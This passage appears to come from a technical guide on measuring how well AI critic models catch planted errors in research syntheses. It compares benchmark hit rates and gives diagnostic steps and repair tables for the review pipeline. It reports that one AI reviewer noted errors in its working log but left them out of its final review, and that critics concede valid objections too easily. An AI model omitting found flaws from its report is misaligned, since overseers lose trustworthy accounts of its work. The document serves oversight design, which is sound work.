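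No published experiment seems to apply this exact test to a critic of syntheses. The closest result comes from *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system, *ProReviewer* itself, mentioned the error in only 27% of the papers, and did about equally well on all three kinds of change. In some of the other papers, it identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

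### How many planted errors current critics find

Recent benchmarks give some idea of what to expect from a working critic. *FLAWS* (2025) is the largest, with 713 errors that undermine a paper's main claims. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers eight fields, including econometrics and genomics.

| Benchmark | Work with planted errors | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5 with a long prompt | 81% |
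| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics papers | Skepthical, which combines several models | 71% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Papers in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *Time to REFLECT* | AI research reports | GPT-5.3-Codex | 48% |
| *FLAWS* | Research papers | GPT-5 | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | Research papers | ProReviewer | 27% |

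These rates are not directly comparable. *FLAWS* allowed each model ten guesses per paper. *Time to REFLECT* had judges score the original and altered reports separately and counted a success only if the original scored higher, so a tie was a failure. The errors also differ in difficulty, and some of the models are much older than others.

The range of hit rates is wide enough to affect the choice of alarm. A critic with a hit rate of 0.39, like GPT-5 in *FLAWS*, would trigger the five-error alarm 35% of the time even if it had not changed. Operators should therefore measure their own critic's hit rate while the critic is known to be working, and set the alarm's limit from that result.

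Totals can also hide weaknesses on particular types of error. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, while Claude Code could have done so but never did. On machine-learning papers, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seems better, retrieval gave no clear advantage. For a narrow subject, a pipeline should therefore probably require the critic to open the sources, not just allow it to.

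A critic may also do better if it reads long reports in parts. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55% when it judged passages separately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 33% to 57%. But judging the whole report worked better for some problems, such as drifting away from the question.

Different models found somewhat different errors. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single system, while running the same model three times found no additional errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, six models together found 83%. Combining models also produces a long list of objections. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 comments per paper to find about seven of the ten planted errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

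### From test results to a repair

A planted-error test is most useful for diagnosis if the pipeline records what happens to each error at every stage. Suppose the critic names 14 of 20 planted errors in its first list and keeps nine of them after an exchange with the producer, who then fixes only three in the next version. The critic can find most errors, but it concedes five objections and the producer doesn't act on another six. A stronger critic would do little to fix either problem.

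A team could use the following procedure:

1. Plant one error in each of twenty pieces and add twenty untouched controls. Save the critic's first list, its final list, the report that people receive and the next version of the work.
2. If the first list misses many errors, review the same pieces in a fresh session with all the sources.
3. For errors that the critic still misses, ask about the passage directly, such as "Does this table support this sentence?"
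4. Give the remaining errors to a different model, and then to a person.
5. If the first list contains the errors but the next version doesn't fix them, find the stage at which each objection disappeared.

Each result suggests a different first repair:

| Result | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The critic catches errors in a fresh session but not in the production conversation | It is lenient towards work in its own replies | Use a fresh session |
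| It catches errors only when asked about the passage | The work is too long or the brief too vague | Review shorter passages with a list of specific checks |
| It misses errors even then, but another model catches them | This model has a blind spot | Add or switch to the other model |
| Several models miss errors that a person catches | The models share a blind spot | Add a human reviewer for that type of error |
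| The first list names errors that the final list omits | The critic concedes too easily | Require evidence to withdraw an objection, or send the first list straight to a judge |
| The final list names errors that the report omits | The software drops objections | Fix the report or the release check |
| The report names errors that the producer leaves in place | The producer can ignore the critic | Make objections binding |
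| The critic objects to controls about as often as to flawed pieces | It objects whether or not there is a flaw | Remove any demand for faults and require evidence for each objection |

A binding objection stops the pipeline from releasing the work until the producer fixes the problem or someone closes the objection with evidence. The option to close it is essential because, in the earlier example with an active critic, 40% of the syntheses that received an objection were sound, and forcing the producer to change them could introduce new errors.

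The case for a human reviewer is strongest when several models miss the same error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, against 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods or lost track of material spread across several files. But GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. A human reviewer is therefore more useful alongside the AI critic than in place of it, and should concentrate on the types of error that the models missed in the test with known errors.

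Rates at the later stages are uncertain because they rest on few cases. In the example, the critic withdrew five of 14 correct objections, or 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 65%. Repeating the test before redesigning the exchange would be sensible. After any repair, the team should test again with new errors, because a prompt adjusted to catch the old ones may work only on those. The best new errors are real mistakes that earlier reviews missed and that were discovered later, since these are known to be hard for the critic to find.
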